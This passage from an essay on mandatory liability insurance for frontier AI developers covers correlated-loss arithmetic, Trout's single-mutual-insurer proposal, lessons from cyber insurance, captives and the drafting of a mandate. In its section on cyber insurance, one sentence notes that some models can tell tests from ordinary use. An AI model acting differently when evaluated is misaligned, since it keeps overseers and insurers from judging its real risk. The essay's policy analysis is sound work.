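Anthropic could easily pay a $20 billion claim, the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company, in cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million of its own shares at $83 each, and the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million by the time it closed. The sale raised about $91.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to more than $220 billion.

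EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' funds to insure themselves. This protects victims only if the company actually reserves the money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so after a disaster, victims might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the company's remaining assets.

### Why insurers hold back

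AI insurers have few past claims to use in setting prices, while car insurers have records of millions of crashes. Companies often settle AI claims in private, and records of last year's model may be little help in predicting losses from this year's. Insurers also cannot predict what a developer would owe for an AI break-in until courts decide whether a company like Hugging Face can recover the cost of one.

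Insurers can cope with uncertainty by charging more, but many losses at once are harder to handle. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (Asianet Newsable). Losses are correlated when they tend to happen together; for example, one flaw in a popular model could in a single day harm every business that uses it.

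Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year (10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million). The losses may be independent, like house fires in different towns, or they may all come from one flaw in a shared model.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100m | $100m |
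| Most years | $80m to $120m | Nothing |
| A bad year that comes about once a century | $124m | $10bn |

If failures are independent, the insurer might keep $100 million in reserve for bad years. If its investors want a 10 per cent return, it must earn $10 million a year on top of the expected loss, so it can charge $11,000 per policy. If failures are shared, it needs about $10 billion in reserve, and the same rate of return costs $1 billion a year. The price rises to $110,000 for a policy that pays at most $1 million. A real insurer could charge less, because the same reserve could also back unrelated risks such as hurricanes, but few businesses would pay anything close to $110,000.

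Past claims may also understate the danger. Suppose that each year every policy has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing on its own and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing with all the others. The expected loss is still about $100 million. But an insurer with 20 years of records would have a 98 per cent chance of never having seen the shared failure, and might think its policies were as safe as house insurance.

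Insurers could spread their policies over several models. With five equally popular models that fail independently, one failure would cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion, though the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Spreading policies helps less if similar training methods give the models similar flaws. An insurer can also limit what it pays for a single event. If it paid at most $500 million for a $10 billion failure, each business would get five cents for every dollar it lost.

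Insuring the developer against a shared failure is even harder. After an insurer pays a business, it can usually take over that business's claim against whoever caused the loss. The insurers of all 10,000 businesses might therefore pursue the same developer, unless its contracts with those businesses limited what it owed. Claims that were small for each business would add up to $10 billion on the developer's policy. If the flaw also harmed people who had never dealt with the developer, no contract would limit their claims.

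### When insurance makes developers more careful

Even if insurers could pay for such losses, moral hazard would remain a problem. In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the paper but could gain customers if governments made AI insurance compulsory.

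In Trout's model, an insurer can do the most good where customers put little pressure on companies to be careful, as with catastrophes that hit outsiders. Trout gives several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care to prevent them. Developers may be judgment-proof or expect a government rescue, and they are racing one another for customers. Many also have optimistic founders, and the most optimistic company may take a risk that all the others would refuse.

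An insurer's price can correct a developer's optimism about risk. If a developer puts the chance of a $20 billion accident at 0.01 per cent a year, it expects to lose $2 million a year. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.5 per cent will charge at least $100 million a year. The developer has a strong reason to prove that its model is safer than the insurer thinks, or to make it safer. But if the insurer has overestimated the risk, its price may delay a useful product for no good reason.

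Safety research is another example, because companies can often copy what their competitors discover. Suppose a new test costs $100 million to develop and would reduce each of five developers' expected losses by $40 million. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $200 million. An insurer that covered all five would expect to pay $200 million less in claims, so it would have a reason to fund the test.

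This works best if the insurer has no competitors, as with the American nuclear pool. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer for the largest developers, ideally a mutual like the shipowners' clubs. Trout also finds that insurance works best where the law makes one party liable without proof of fault.

Developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer on their own, so Trout would have the government require insurance. The mandate would cover only a few developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would set high limits and restrict who could provide the cover. Trout thinks a broader mandate with low limits and a free choice of insurer would be worse. If every AI company had to buy $50 million of cover from any insurer it liked, the requirement would barely affect a developer with $200 billion.

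If competing developers formed a mutual insurer, they might agree to be lenient with one another, or refuse to admit a start-up that needed cover to enter the market. Regulators would therefore have to supervise the mutual's admissions and prices. The mutual would also have few members to share a loss. If five developers split a $50 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion, which Anthropic could afford but a smaller developer might not.

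### The experience of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful about insurance because of its record in computer security. Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the 1990s, and advocates expected them to learn which defences worked and make their customers adopt them. But insurers relied heavily on questionnaires, and a company could give the right answers without being secure. They also competed for customers, so an insurer that demanded too much could lose business to one that demanded less.

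Fear of lawsuits made it harder for insurers to learn from cyberattacks. After an attack, lawyers often manage the investigation to keep its findings out of court. They may tell investigators not to write a full report or not to share one with the insurer. The insurer then pays the claim without finding out what went wrong. A developer's lawyers would have the same reason to keep findings secret after an AI accident, and a larger liability would make them more cautious.

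Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. Many insurers then began to require backups and a second login step. They could pressure customers once they knew which precautions mattered, but they acted only after paying many claims. With catastrophic AI risk, everyone, including insurers, would want such requirements in place before the first claim.

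Under Trout's framework, the failures Schwarcz and Wolff describe would be evidence against a competitive AI insurance market more than against AI insurance in general. Cyber insurers compete to cover many small companies, each with its own computer system, against criminals who keep changing their methods. A single insurer for a few large AI developers could employ specialists to inspect each one and refuse to cover any that withheld its records.

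Having a single insurer addresses the point about competition better than the point about knowledge. It could demand every safety report a developer had written, but it would still have to judge whether the tests could detect a dangerous model. Nuclear engineers knew fairly well how reactors could fail before insurers began inspecting them. AI researchers are much less sure how their models could fail, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

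### Whether insurance follows a developer abroad

If insurers learned to judge AI developers, they could apply the same standard in many countries. An insurer that covers damage in Germany faces the same loss whether the developer trained its model in California or Abu Dhabi, so it can demand the same tests in both places. Local insurers also rely on a small group of global reinsurers such as Munich Re and Swiss Re. If these reinsurers refused to back policies for untested models, the developer of such a model would have trouble finding a large policy almost anywhere.

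Lloyd's of London used this kind of influence in 2023, when it made its insurers exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their specialist cyber policies. Businesses in many countries had to accept the new terms, although no government had passed a law requiring them. But insurers can agree fairly easily to stop covering a risk. A shared safety standard would be harder to maintain, because insurers would have to keep paying for inspections and one that skipped them could charge less.

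A developer can also avoid outside insurers by setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Many large companies have one, often in a place such as Bermuda or Vermont. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed the idea.

A captive can be useful if it holds money that its owner cannot spend on anything else. It can also buy reinsurance, which exposes an outside company to some of the losses. But a pure captive, which insures only its owner, provides no independent assessment of the developer's risks. Suppose the law required only that a developer have a policy for $10 billion. A developer could create a captive with $500 million and no reinsurance, and the captive could issue that policy. After a $10 billion accident, victims would get $500 million from the captive and would have to pursue the developer for the rest.

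Trout would therefore not let developers use pure captives to meet the mandate. That seems right, although a ban on captives alone would not stop a developer from buying cover from a weak insurer abroad. An offshore address does not reliably show that an insurer is weak, since Bermuda is home to some of the world's largest reinsurers. The relevant tests are whether the insurer has enough money and whether victims can reach it.

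Governments could also offer their own developers insurance on easier terms. A Chinese developer, for example, could buy cover from a state-owned insurer that ignored the advice of reinsurers in Munich or Zurich when setting its price. If the insurer had no assets in Germany, the policy might not help the factory's owner, much as doubtful Russian insurance on a tanker might not help a country facing a spill.

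The richest developers can pay most claims themselves, so they can go without outside insurance. An insurer that threatens to refuse cover therefore has little power over them. A smaller developer may need a policy to win customers such as banks and hospitals, so an insurer could influence its behaviour wherever it was based. Without a mandate, insurers will have the least influence over some of the companies that train the most powerful models.

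### What a mandate would have to specify

If a law required only that developers be insured, they could easily comply by buying a nearly worthless policy. The main choices for legislators are these.

| What the law must define | How a developer could exploit a gap | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activities that need cover | Keep a powerful model for internal use | Cover training, testing and internal use as well as sales |
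| Losses the policy must pay for | Buy a policy that excludes outsiders or financial loss | List the required losses and forbid other exclusions |
| Acceptable insurers | Use a pure captive or an insurer with little money | Approve each insurer and require assets in the country |
| Limit on payments | Let one early claim use up the year's cover | Require the developer to restore the full amount after a claim |
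| Time allowed for claims | Cancel the policy before victims sue | Require cover for later claims over earlier harm |

Legislators could easily overlook whether a developer's insurance will cover claims made after it leaves. Some policies cover harm that happens while they are in force, whenever the victim sues. Others, including most cyber and professional policies, cover only claims made during the policy period. Suppose an AI agent damages a factory in 2028, the developer leaves the market and cancels its policy in 2029, and the factory's owner identifies the agent and sues in 2030. A policy of the first kind would pay, but one of the second kind usually would not. A developer that was fully insured on the day of the accident could therefore leave and have no cover for the claim. The law could prevent this by requiring a departing developer to buy several more years of cover before it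 cancels its policy.

The hardest choice is how much insurance to require. A requirement of $100 billion could amount to a ban, but most large developers could meet a $1 billion requirement without changing anything. A government could start near $20 billion, which Trout thinks insurers could provide, and make developers set aside their own money, in an account that only victims could draw on, to cover losses above that.

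Rich developers will ask to insure themselves, and there is a reasonable case for letting them provide most of the money. But the law could require an outside insurer to cover part of the risk. If a developer funded $18 billion of a $20 billion requirement and an insurer covered the other $2 billion, the insurer would have good reason to inspect the model. It would have less reason if it paid only after the developer's $18 billion had run out, because most accidents would cost it nothing. The insurer should therefore pay a tenth of every claim, starting with the first dollar.

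The law must also help insurers learn from accidents and near misses. It could require developers to report them to their insurer and forbid courts from using those reports as evidence of fault. Victims could still sue using other evidence, including the developer's original test records. The reporting rules would reduce the secrecy that has held back cyber insurers, but a developer that tested its models abroad could still hide a near miss from an insurer with no right to inspect the site. The insurance policy could grant that right wherever the developer worked, because a contract can cover sites abroad, where a national inspector has no authority.
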